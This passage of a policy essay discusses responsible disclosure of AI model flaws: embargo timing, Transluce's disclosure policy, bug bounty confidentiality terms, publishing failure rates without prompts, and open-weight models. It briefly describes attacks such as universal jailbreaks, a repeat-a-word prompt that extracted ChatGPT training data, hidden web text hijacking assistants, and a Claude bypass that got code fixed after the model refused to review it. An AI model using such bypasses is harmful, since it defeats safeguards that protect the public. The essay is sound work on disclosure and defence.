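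After a partial repair, the flaw still does harm, and publishing the method can increase that harm. Suppose the repair on day 30 removes 90% of the harm, leaving 0.1 units a day if the method is secret and 0.5 if it is public. If the model stays in use for another 300 days, publishing the method on the day of the repair adds 120 units of harm, four times as much as the flaw did during the embargo. Someone who has installed a complete software patch doesn't face this extra risk.

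The numbers here are invented, and nobody can measure $a$ and $b$ precisely. But a researcher can often tell whether publication would mainly help attackers or users, and whether the vendor is working on a repair, which is enough to decide many cases.

### Publishing without notice

Academic researchers who study attacks on machine learning have traditionally not used embargoes. In 2020, Spring and colleagues called this practice a "zero notification paradigm", in which researchers publish without first warning the people who develop or use the method they attack. Some software security specialists also favour publishing without warning, but most don't. Spring and colleagues thought the two customs would almost certainly clash once somebody published an attack on a widely used product.

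The academic habit of publishing without an embargo grew out of work on general weaknesses, where it makes sense. A weakness in gradient descent, for example, has no vendor to prepare a patch. Publication lets other researchers look for defences and warns engineers before they build a classifier into something important. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attack on one company's chatbot that readers could copy immediately.

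By 2023 some researchers were following the software custom. Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce pieces of its training data, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. This case was close to the first row of the table, because OpenAI alone controlled the model and could block the prompt on its servers, while people whose details appeared in the training data could do little with an early warning. But 90 days suits blocking a prompt better than removing what a model has memorised, which may require new training.

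### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that treats different kinds of flaws differently. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that could meaningfully help malicious people do harm soon, and that has a specific and feasible technical fix. This includes ordinary security bugs and the most serious safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. For these vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

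Behavioural flaws include most other problems with a model's behaviour, such as sycophancy, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, publicity might help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

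These considerations are close to the quantities in the calculation above, and they seem to be the right ones. But some flaws don't fit the categories well. Transluce's policy names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix doesn't meet the policy's definition. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy in a few days, even though sycophancy is on Transluce's list of behavioural flaws. Case-by-case judgement can handle both, but a developer can't tell in advance how much notice it will get.

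The policy has exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a chemical weapon, and it may remove personal information. It may also withhold some attack prompts so it can use them later to test the developer's fix.

Another exception allows Transluce to publish without notifying developers who lack a reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or who have a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers fairly, and researchers who expect a lawsuit may understandably choose not to contact the developer first. But if Transluce published a working attack without notice, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the developer's legal policy. The exception seems easier to justify for behavioural flaws, where publicity mostly helps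 users.

Transluce may be unable to follow its policy if it has signed a confidentiality agreement to get special access to a model. It says it will try to follow the spirit of the policy as far as such agreements allow.

### Confidentiality agreements in bounty programmes

AI companies have a good reason to ask for confidentiality, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it, and a jailbreak for biological weapons could do enormous harm in that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this reason, but they object that current agreements set no end date for the silence, even after a fix. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a researcher typically stayed silent for a few months and could still warn other affected parties privately.

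They think indefinite silence protects companies' reputations more than public safety. Policymakers and customers can't find out how often outsiders break a model's safeguards or how long repairs take. Other vendors may not hear about a method that also works on their models. Suppose one vendor repairs its model on day 30, but nobody tells a competitor, which leaves the same weakness open for a year. In the units used above, the competitor's model alone would do 365 units of harm, most of which a private warning could have prevented.

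Strict terms may also drive researchers away, so an agreement meant to keep jailbreaks secret could make some of them public sooner. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. They also cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious finder may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of a non-disclosure agreement before they report a vulnerability, because it may be too late afterwards.

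Anthropic's publication rules depend on whether it is reporting a flaw or receiving the report. When it finds a serious bug in someone else's software, its usual wait before publishing will soon be 30 days. But people who report biological jailbreaks to its bounty programme may have to stay silent indefinitely. The difference is partly justified, because a jailbreak that has been fixed may still help attackers find a variant that works. That risk is a reason to keep the method secret, but not the fact that the jailbreak existed. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks already lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

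Under the narrower agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, researchers could describe their work in general terms, without full prompts or harmful answers, once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. This addresses the companies' stated concern and limits how long researchers must stay silent. A company might object that even a general description will encourage attackers to look for the method, but that risk is probably small for universal jailbreaks, since OpenAI openly accepts that some probably exist for any model.

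### Publishing the rate without the prompt

Partial publication has a long history in software. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, it continued to withhold exploits, programs that show how to use a vulnerability. Willis (2025) announced in July that Project Zero would publish the vendor, product, report date and deadline about a week after reporting a bug. Project Zero would keep technical details and demonstration code private until the deadline, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

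Flaws in models are well suited to partial disclosure, because a failure rate can be useful without the prompts that produced it. A notice about a jailbreak could state that a method got complete answers to 46 of 50 dangerous biology questions from a named model version in October, and to 3 of 50 after the vendor added a filter in November. Customers would learn how badly the safeguards had failed and how well the filter had worked, while attackers would learn that a method had existed but not what it was.

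Zorz reports OpenAI's warning that "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". For example, saying that Claude Fable 5 would fix insecure code after refusing to review it explains most of the bypass that took the model offline. A notice about a bypass this simple would have to leave out the type of method entirely, whereas a notice about a method that took specialists months to find could probably include more detail.

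Readers can't check a rate without the prompts, so a vendor could publish a flatteringly low figure, or a researcher looking for attention could publish an alarmingly high one. One solution is to give the full method to an independent tester, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which could repeat the test and publicly confirm the figure. The tester would need to know how the researcher chose the questions and judged the answers, and the notice can usually include that information without helping anyone attack the model.

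Most flaws that involve no attacker can be published in full. For example, the prompts that make an assistant confuse micrograms with milligrams are ordinary questions about medicines. Publishing them lets other people test their own products, and only personal details need to be removed.

### Open-weight models

When a model's weights are public, an embargo can give the developer time to prepare a better version, but it can't protect people from copies already in circulation. What a researcher should publish depends on who uses those copies and why.

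If the flaw harms the people who run the model, they need to know about it. Suppose hidden text in a web page can hijack any assistant built on a certain open-weight model. Only a public notice can reach everyone who has downloaded the model, though a short embargo could give the developer time to test a new version or a filter first. Attackers will read the notice too, but the people running the model can then protect themselves.

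Publishing a jailbreak prompt may give little help to an attacker who runs the model, because they can already train it to stop refusing. In the calculation, $a$ and $b$ are then nearly equal. The prompt still helps people who lack the skill or equipment to train the model, and it puts products that offer the model to the public through a website at risk. Publication matters even more if the same prompt works on stronger hosted models, whose vendors need time to respond.

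Transluce's exception for harmful information applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. But if a model gives correct instructions for making a chemical weapon, those instructions work whether or not the model ever changes. No embargo would make them safe to publish, so the researcher should leave them out permanently. A notice could still state that the model gives such instructions and how often, which would help companies decide whether to offer the model and governments judge the risk of the next release.
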